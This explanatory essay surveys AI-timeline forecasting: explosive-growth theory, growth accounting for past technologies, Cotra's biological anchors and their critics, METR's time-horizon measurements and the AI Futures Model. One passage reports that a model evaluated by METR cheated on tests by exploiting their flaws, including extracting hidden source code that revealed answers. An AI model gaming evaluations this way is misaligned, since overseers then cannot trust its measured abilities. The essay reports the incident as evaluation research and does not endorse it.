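*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) illustrates a theory of accelerating growth with a small, poor population that needs 100 new ideas, such as better ways to farm, to double in size. Finding the first 100 takes 3,000 years. The doubled population finds the next 100 sooner, so it doubles again in less time. Growth keeps speeding up as long as more output leads to more people and more people lead to more ideas.

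In the richer countries this loop broke in about 1880, when families began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier, a change demographers call the demographic transition. New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous. Ideas also became harder to find, so a growing number of researchers produced only steady growth. The demographic transition eventually made von Foerster's projection wrong as well. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science for *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, soon after von Foerster's paper appeared, and the population is now about 8.3 billion.

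If this theory is correct, Roodman's curve describes a world in which more output leads to more people, and extending it past 1880 requires a reason to think that this loop will start again. Davidson's reason is that AI might do the work of researchers, so that more output could lead to more researchers. Growth models with machine labour show the consequences. Without such AI, growth is more likely to slow under the theory, because population growth is falling and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too. Davidson gives a probability of at least 10 percent to AI-driven explosive growth this century, and at least 25 percent to growth slowing so much by 2100 that the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

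Roodman is less satisfied with explanations of the steady period. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person grew at a nearly constant rate throughout. Standard growth models produce constant growth only if the modeller assumes that some input grows at a constant rate. Davidson agrees that this is a difficulty and takes it as a sign that the steady period may be temporary, which leaves open whether faster or slower growth comes next.

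### How good are the early data?

The case for explosive growth depends on the growth rate having risen gradually over thousands of years. A single jump around the Industrial Revolution would give much less reason to expect another. It is hard to tell from the early figures which of these happened. Roodman takes his population estimates for years before 1900 mostly from one atlas, and a separate database gives the uncertainty of such estimates as 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. He has no estimates of income per person for most dates before 1500, so he assumes that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that survivors of the Black Death in Europe became better off.

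To test the effect of such errors, Roodman raised or lowered all the estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, which moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. The model is therefore robust to errors that all run in one direction and are larger for older estimates, but this test does not show that growth rose smoothly between the data points.

In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the population curve using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth was roughly exponential at first, then gradually accelerated, and followed the runaway pattern only from about 1700. Ben Garfinkel, who wrote *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, has proposed that the growth rate rose in one slow step between 1500 and 1900, perhaps after an earlier step when farming began. Davidson accepts that the growth rate may have been roughly constant from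 5000 BCE to 1500.

Some evidence for the loop does not depend on these series. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had little or no contact with one another until about 1500. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the theory predicts. An exact match had a 1 in 120 probability of occurring by chance. But five regions are a small sample, and Davidson points out that Eurasia also began with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

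### Jones's review and Davidson's answers

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and found 30 percent growth very unlikely. His *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* first objects to measuring increases in the growth rate as multiples. Growth before 1800 was so close to zero that the multiple depends almost entirely on the starting estimate. If growth was 0.03 percent, it has already risen a hundredfold to 3 percent, and by the same reasoning it could next reach 300 percent. In his view, history firmly establishes only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

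Davidson concedes that the multiple is sensitive to the starting figure, but imagines two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already increased tenfold, to 0.3 percent, and might do so again. The other replies that history has only shown an increase of 0.3 points, and that 3 percent would be absurd. The second economist would have been wrong. Davidson also suggests counting only growth rates that societies sustained through several doublings, so that no one can choose an arbitrarily low starting point. His example shows that Jones's rule can fail, but the rule would have worked well in 1900, when growth was about to reach 3 percent and the next tenfold rise did not follow.

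Jones then asks what 30 percent growth would involve. Incomes would rise about a thousandfold in 25 years. By comparison, average income in the United States today is only about a hundred times what a person needs to avoid starvation. Firms would have to replace most of their equipment repeatedly, and the owners and workers who lost out would try to stop them.

Davidson answers that much of the increase might need little new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year. If everyone did, world income per person would be a hundred times higher, which would take about 18 years at 30 percent growth. This is not very convincing, because rich people spend their money on large houses, travel and other people's time, and supplying those to eight billion people would require a vast amount of building. His argument is stronger for services such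 as medicine, law, teaching and software, where one capable AI system could serve any number of customers as soon as it existed. Where the law requires a human professional, he expects that person to approve work done by AI.

Jones's strongest evidence is more recent. The cost of computation has improved by more than 30 percent a year for decades, and computers help with a widening range of work, including research. Yet US productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. He attributes this to the tasks that computers do not improve.

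### Growth accounting for steam, electricity and computers

Economists who study earlier technologies usually start from growth accounting, which splits output growth between labour, capital and TFP. To find what one technology added to output per hour, they calculate

(share of income earned by the technology's equipment × growth of that equipment per hour worked) + (share of output from the industry that makes it × TFP growth in that industry)

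If income from steam engines is 1 percent of national income and the number of engines per hour worked grows by 10 percent a year, they add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth. A new technology adds little at first, even if it spreads quickly, because its share of income is small.

Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied this method to Britain, counting railways and steamships as well as stationary engines.

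| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in output per hour (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam power is the technology most closely associated with the Industrial Revolution, but even at its peak it added less than half a percentage point a year to growth. That peak came about a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines burned so much coal that water wheels were often cheaper, and the large gains came only with high-pressure engines after 1850.

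Electricity was faster. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) traces electrification from the first central power stations in the early 1880s. Electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and did not supply half until about 1920. TFP growth in manufacturing then rose by about five percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and David attributes roughly half of that increase to electric motors.

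The forty-year delay had a practical cause. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, usually on several floors. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big savings came when each machine had its own motor, because the factory could then be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work. Few owners would tear down a sound building to do this, and engineers and managers first had to learn how to design the new kind. Households took even longer. Davidson dates electrification as a whole in Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950, and notes that explosive growth would mean completing a change of that size in seven years.

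Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. It appeared there in the late 1990s, some 25 years after the first microprocessor. US productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, 2000) attributes about two-thirds of the rise to making and using information technology. Productivity growth slowed again in the following decade.

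### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may be a measurement error. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) argue that firms must invest in new processes, training and software before a technology makes them more productive, and that national accounts miss much of this investment.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it moves five of them to redesigning its processes. Measured output drops to 95 with the same number of workers, so productivity seems to fall by 5 percent, even though the five are producing a valuable asset. When they return to their old jobs, the new processes raise output to 108, and productivity seems to jump by almost 14 percent because the statistics do not count the asset as an input. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

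Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the missing investment from stock-market values, since investors will pay more for a firm that owns useful assets its accounts leave out. After adjusting for such investment related to computer hardware and software, they put the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 at 15.9 percent above the official figure. This is a large correction, but it is spread over several decades, so it changes the growth rate only slightly. The J-curve also makes early disappointment hard to interpret, because measured productivity will be weak at first whether firms are preparing for a great technology or wasting their money on a poor one.

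### Does a technology that replaces thinking belong in this class?

Computers are the best argument for grouping AI with earlier technologies. They took over a great deal of mental work, from payrolls to engineering calculations, which raised growth somewhat for a few years. AI also needs new equipment and new ways of working, and people who stand to lose from it can obstruct it, as they could earlier machines.

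The argument against projecting from earlier technologies is that the reasons their effects were small and slow may not fully apply to AI. Factory owners waited decades for electricity to pay off, largely because people had to work out how to use it and teach others. An AI system that could do the work of those engineers and managers would speed up its own adoption, which electricity could not do. Adoption would still have to wait for buildings, power plants and permits.

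The size of the effect could differ even more than the delay. In growth accounting, equipment that earns 2 percent of national income and grows by 20 percent a year adds 0.4 percentage points to growth, about as much as steam did at its peak. If the equipment earned 40 percent of income instead, it would add 8 points. Steam engines and computers never came near that share because they needed workers alongside them, and most of the income went to the workers. Machines that could do most of those workers' jobs might reach that share, if it did not shrink as the machines became plentiful.

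Whether AI is comparable to steam and electricity therefore depends on how much it can do without people. As long as it mainly assists them, the earlier technologies are a good guide, and they suggest gains of around a percentage point a year or less after a long delay. They provide little evidence about AI that can do nearly all work, including research and the reorganisation of firms. AI's modest measured effect on output so far does not show which case applies, since electricity's effect was also small after its first two decades.

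## Anchoring forecasts on the computing power of the brain

To forecast when AI could do nearly all work without people, some researchers start from the amount of computation a human brain performs. A known quantity used in this way is called an anchor. These researchers use the brain because it can already do that work, and economic history does not show when AI could.

The method has three steps. Researchers estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, which means adjusting it by trial and error until it performs well. They project how much computation the best-funded project could buy in each future year. Then they look for the first year *t* in which

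*S*(*t*) × *h*(*t*) × *a*(*t*) ≥ *R*

where *S* is spending on the largest training run, *h* is the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar buys, and *R* is the number of operations that training would need with the algorithms of a base year. Better algorithms reduce that number, and *a* is the factor by which they have done so since. The left-hand side is called effective compute.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of this argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He scaled up from the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, and expected a personal computer to match it by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), used 10^16 operations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. Neither estimated the cost of training such a machine, which is far higher than the cost of running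 it.

### Cotra's six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) bases its forecast on the computation needed to train a transformative system. Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and assumes that a transformative system would need ten times as many, because human designs are probably less efficient. She finds no single way to estimate the computation that "trained" the brain, so she uses six and gives each a probability of being the right guide to what training an AI would require.

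| Anchor | Feedback arrives after | Operations needed with 2020 algorithms (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain from birth to age 32 | – | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
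| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution: all animal brains since the first neurons | – | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | – | 10% |

Cotra calculates two of the anchors by multiplication. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 in total. Cotra multiplies this total by a thousand because AI systems need much more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, learned from about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. For evolution, she multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at a time, each with a nervous system that performs about 10^4 operations a second, like a tiny worm's. The total is 10^41 operations.

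For the three neural-network anchors, she uses a formula based on how existing systems behave:

training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of operations the system performs per second, and *P* is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. *K* × *P*^α is the number of trials the system needs, with *K* about 1,700 and α about 0.8. *H*, the effective horizon length, is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better. (Seconds here are subjective: one second is the time in which the system handles as much data as a person does in a second.)

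A system that runs at 10^16 operations a second would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and would need around 6.5 × 10^14 trials to train. If each trial takes nine hours, the middle of the medium range, training takes about 2 × 10^35 operations. Cotra repeats the calculation with a range of values for each input, and her median estimate is somewhat lower.

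She considers *H* the largest source of uncertainty. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, so *H* could be about a second. But a transformative system would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over whole generations, which suggests that *H* could be months or years.

Training will probably mix short and long tasks, and a small share of long ones can account for most of the computation. Suppose tasks last from one second to a billion seconds in tenfold steps, and developers give the shortest tasks a fixed share of the training data, the next shortest the same share of what remains, and so on. *H* is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. Training takes about 150,000 times as much computation in the second case.

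The genome anchor keeps the brain's computing speed and evolution's long horizon but reduces the number of parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in human DNA. Cotra tests it by estimating the cost of training a small system to learn an unfamiliar video game within an hour. Her usual formula gives about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it by 2020. If the genome determined the number of trials, the cost would be under $3 million, and she thinks someone would already have succeeded. She therefore gives the anchor a low weight.

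A similar argument counts against the lifetime anchor. If 10^24 operations or a little more were enough to train a transformative model, several companies could have afforded the training by 2020 and made enormous profits. When Cotra removes the amounts of computation that such companies would probably have tried, the lifetime anchor loses about 30 percent of its probability and its median rises from 10^27 to 10^28.

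### From computation to a date

Cotra then projects how much computation developers can afford. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. She also assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1 percent of the output of the largest national economy. In her model, better algorithms halve the computation needed about every two to three years, with a limit on the total gain that depends on the anchor.

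The medium-horizon anchor shows how the lines cross. Cotra starts from a $1 billion training run in 2025, at 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar. For this anchor, she assumes that better algorithms halve the computation required every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction. If each trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit, the figures are roughly as follows.

| Year | Spending on the largest run | Operations per dollar | Operations affordable | Operations needed |
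|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 3 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2045 | $440 billion (limit) | 10^20 | 5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

Across all the anchors, the computation has about an 8 percent chance of being affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median year is 2052. Epoch AI reports that Cotra rounded this to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. If the requirement exceeds every anchor, she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

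She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI arriving in the near term, because it leaves out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought its probabilities for later dates were too low, because researchers would probably find routes to transformative AI other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the pace of research until the transformative system exists. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, drops this assumption. In its model, AI that can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms speeds up the arrival of the next system, which can do more of that work.

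The model's central quantity is the gap in effective compute between AI that could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could perform all of them. Davidson's best guess for this gap is a factor of 10,000. He interpolates between the two levels, so each increase in effective compute automates more tasks, including research tasks. Investment also rises as AI becomes more useful.

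If effective compute grew a steady 3.6-fold a year, it would take about seven years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. The median in Davidson's simulation is three years because growth speeds up along the way. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that the model projects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Epoch AI's GATE also makes automation depend on effective compute, but it models the whole economy.

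The acceleration depends on how wide the gap is, which is hard to measure before AI has crossed much of it. The model also includes no delay between when AI can do a task and when firms use it for that task. That may be reasonable for AI companies' own research, but factories and hospitals will take longer to adopt AI.

### How the inputs turned out

By 2025 there were enough data to check the assumed growth rates. John Crox compared them with Epoch AI's measurements in a scorecard that Alexander discusses in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because developers used about 3.6 times as much computation each year and better algorithms made that computation about 3 times as effective.

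Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, although they left out the growing length of training runs. Their large error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30 percent a year when the actual rate was 200 percent. In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10^23 operations, roughly 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the medium-horizon requirement. The number of years needed to close that gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

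| Growth in effective compute | Factor per year | Years to close the gap | Year, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions for after 2025 (medium horizon) | 2.64 | 28 | 2048 |
| Assumed rate in Crox's scorecard | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, with algorithms corrected | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Observed rate | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the assumed rate of algorithmic progress alone accounts for nine years of the ten-year difference between forecasts using the assumed and observed rates. When Crox put the observed figures into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

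Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson had also used. She assumed slower progress than the study found, because researchers can improve more quickly on a narrow test than on a broad ability. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* noted that she had put most of her effort into the computation required and comparatively little into the trends. Later research found that progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. According to Alexander, the image test was an easy task by then.

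The observed rate is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. The slow end of that interval is close to Cotra's assumption. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review, cites this estimate and two others, which imply halving times of 6 and 7.5 months.

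A far higher figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks the least computation any developer has needed to match the ability of an existing system. Combined with 3.6-fold growth in computation, a 60-fold yearly gain would have closed Cotra's gap by about 2025. Transformative AI evidently did not result, so either the gap is wider than she estimated or catching up is easier than advancing. The second seems likely, because a developer catching up can copy methods and even learn from the outputs of better systems.

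The faster rate also conflicts with Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would reach her thousandfold limit for the medium-horizon anchor in a little over six years. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations will be feasible by 2030. Ten years of threefold gains would make such a run equivalent to about 10^34 operations with 2020 algorithms, which is more than the short-horizon and genome anchors require and about a third of the medium-horizon figure. With the limit, it would be equivalent to only 2 × 10^32. Anyone who corrects the rate therefore also has to decide whether to keep the limit, and a few years of fast progress are not enough to show where it lies.

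### Whether the anchors carry information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He saw no reason to estimate what a machine would need from the computation in brains or evolution, since engineers will not build intelligence the way biology did. He also expected new methods that could not be modeled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. If the current approach would succeed only in the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find a better one first. In *Biological Anchors*, an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that Yudkowsky offered few dates of his own, apart from a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030.

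In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky answers that most of this criticism concerns assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that Cotra's report explicitly does not make. Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. By early 2026 no new approach had replaced the one Cotra extrapolated, and progress had remained smooth enough to measure. But Yudkowsky had expected transformative AI before 2050 through either existing methods or new ones, and existing methods now seem likely to produce it by then.

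Alexander defends the anchors mainly by arguing that the extreme ones roughly cancel, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized system with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. In the rough calculation above, that anchor gives about 2045, compared with 2052 for the full mixture. This difference is small next to the effect of algorithmic progress.

A critic replied to Alexander that the extreme anchors do not become sensible by cancelling each other out. Averaging rough guesses works when each is off by a modest factor. For example, five independent inputs that are each wrong by a factor of two typically produce a combined error of less than a factor of five. Averaging fails if the process that generates the guesses has no connection to the answer. The critic considers the evolution anchor such a case, because it consists mostly of computation in worms that had nothing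 to do with how humans became intelligent. This is a fair objection to the upper end of Cotra's distribution, but it matters less for her median, which depends mainly on the neural-network anchors.

The same critic disputed that methods had stayed the same. Since 2024, developers have gained a great deal by letting AI systems compute for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander regards this as a bend in the trend, too small to matter over 12 orders of magnitude. But it matters for Cotra's method, which counts only the computation used in training. If a system can do more by computing for longer when it is used, the amount of training it needs depends on how long it computes.

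David Schneider-Joseph raised another problem, which Alexander repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra judged how far AI fell short of the brain partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But at her own rate for the medium-horizon anchor, 20 years of better algorithms reduce the computation needed a thousandfold, so the same answer cannot be right for both dates. Assigning her requirement to 2020 is therefore partly arbitrary. A thousandfold error in either direction would move the forecast date by about seven years at her assumed 2.64-fold annual growth, or three years at the observed rate.

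The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates an assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper. If it does so for long enough, developers can afford even to rerun evolution. Alexander replied that the model is still useful because it calculates when this happens. Nostalgebraist was right that one or two inputs drove the result, and had mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper. The assumption about falling prices, however, turned out not to be the weak point.

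Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, similarly criticised Cotra for using single values rather than ranges for the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress. Her 20 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the computing requirement made the model look cautious, but its dates depended largely on a fixed growth rate. A range that included threefold yearly gains would have put more probability on the early 2030s.

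### Bounds instead of dates

Karnofsky accepts many of these weaknesses. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he expects transformative AI to emerge from many systems that gradually take over more tasks, and he doubts that anyone will train a single system by brute force. He contrasts the method with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are certain to matter, such as whether developers can find suitable training data.

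He still considers the method useful for judging which forecasts would be surprising. By 2060, developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived. In other contexts he would translate such surprise into a probability of 60 to 65 percent, but he lowers it here because he thinks forecasts this dramatic carry some burden of proof.

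| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

This defence works better for the late dates than for the early one. Faster growth in effective compute strengthens the argument that developers will have plenty of computation by 2060. Karnofsky's ranges are so wide because it is still a matter of judgement whether that much computation is enough.

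Karnofsky set his upper limit of 50 percent for 2036 partly because he thought developers could hardly afford long-horizon training by then, if it turned out to be necessary. At the observed rate, effective compute would grow by 15 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2035, enough to reach even the long-horizon anchor. Limits on power and chips may slow growth well before that, and developers may still lack the right training data. But Cotra's original projections no longer support the 50 percent limit, so anyone who defends it now has to argue from those obstacles.

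## Extrapolating measured AI progress

Cotra had to estimate the computation needed for a transformative system from brains and evolution because no AI system in 2020 was close enough for anyone to measure the remaining distance. By 2025, some systems could do hours of a programmer's work, and researchers had begun to record how quickly that amount was growing. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, therefore bases its estimate on a test instead of biology. It still measures progress in effective compute, but it sets the amount needed by projecting when AI will reach a certain score on the test.

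Most tests can't be used to extrapolate AI progress over long periods. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon answer nearly every question on a new test correctly. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with those from the old one. Measuring a long trend requires a scale that covers both weak and strong systems.

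### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, uses human working time as that scale. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, combined three sets of mostly software tasks, from steps that take a programmer a second to research problems that take a full day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it relies mainly on expert estimates. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

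*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the time horizon, the task length at which *P* is 50 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeded four times in five, was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in the LessWrong forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. On the fitted curve, GPT-5 would have about a 23 percent chance of completing a ten-hour task.

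The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Results also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks at about its horizon, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR found that the horizons of leading models from 2019 to early 2025 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, doubling about every seven months. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a fixed date, but both fitted much worse.

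### Version 1.1 and the strongest models of 2026

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task set, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimates the rest.

The new tasks made the recent trend steeper, although the models themselves had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The last two columns of this table extend the version 1.1 trends from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

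| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Horizon of a working month (167 hours) | Horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | early 2028 | early 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | mid-2027 | autumn 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 |

Even the starting point for extrapolation is uncertain. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 hours in March after correcting an error, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, going from 5 to 66 hours takes 16 months. The interval is wide because METR can't find a system's limit without tasks that the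 system fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones.

In May METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. In June METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

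Version 1.1 can therefore show that the strongest models of late 2026 have time horizons longer than two working days, but not how much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, uses a new set of tasks, including more open-ended and far longer ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

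Extending the scale is also expensive. At $150 an hour, a single human attempt at a month-long task costs about $25,000.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with a model that extended METR's trend to a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers, but faster and in many copies. The project's December 2025 model uses a slightly easier first milestone and projects progress well beyond it.

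| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can also replace all of the project's human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Leads the project's best human researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
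| Artificial Superintelligence | Leads the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they lead the median professional |

The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder. It starts from METR's trend and a guess about the time horizon at which AI could take over all coding, then adjusts the trend for three influences. Shortages of chips, power, investment or skilled staff would slow the trend by slowing the growth of computation and research. The trend would speed up if AI accelerated AI research, or if each doubling of the horizon tended to be easier than the last.

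In the second stage, AI acquires what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The length of this stage depends on how good AI already is at this when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the project. In the third stage, AI does all the research on its successors. This stage takes months in some simulations, while in others progress slows until more computing power is available.

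With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the *AI 2027* model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. Corrections to the model moved the date more than new evidence did. About two years of the difference arise because the new model estimates that AI will speed up research less before the milestone. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research, and an error exaggerated how much partly capable systems would speed up that research. Three other changes add roughly a year each: slower growth in computation and staff, a limit on computation for experiments, and revised inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend.

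### Does each doubling get easier?

The pseudonymous blogger titotal argued in 2025 that the *AI 2027* forecast depended less on METR's data than on an assumption about how much easier each doubling becomes. In one version of that model, every doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time *T* and each one takes a fraction *r* of the time of the last, then *n* doublings take

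*T* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

If the horizon's first doubling takes time *T* and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, with *r* below 1, then infinitely many doublings take a total of *T*/(1 − *r*). The horizon therefore becomes infinite in finite time, as world output does in Roodman's model. With a first doubling of six months and *r* = 0.9, this happens after five years, regardless of the horizon's length today.

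The table shows how many months it takes to get from a 12-hour horizon to each of three possible requirements, if the first doubling takes six months.

| Horizon needed | Each doubling takes 10% longer | Same time | 10% less | 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 26 | 23 | 20 | 17 |
| One working year | 61 | 44 | 32 | 24 |
| 100 working years | 168 | 84 | 46 | 29 |

The disputed assumption hardly matters if a month is enough to automate coding, but it largely determines the date if 100 years are needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is unsure which requirement is closer to the truth.

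One reader who set this input to a plain exponential got 2042 for fully automated coding. Kokotajlo made the same change to the December model with his own inputs and got 2034, five years later than with his preferred setting. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, he got 2030. The gap between 2042 and 2034 suggests that the other inputs matter a good deal too.

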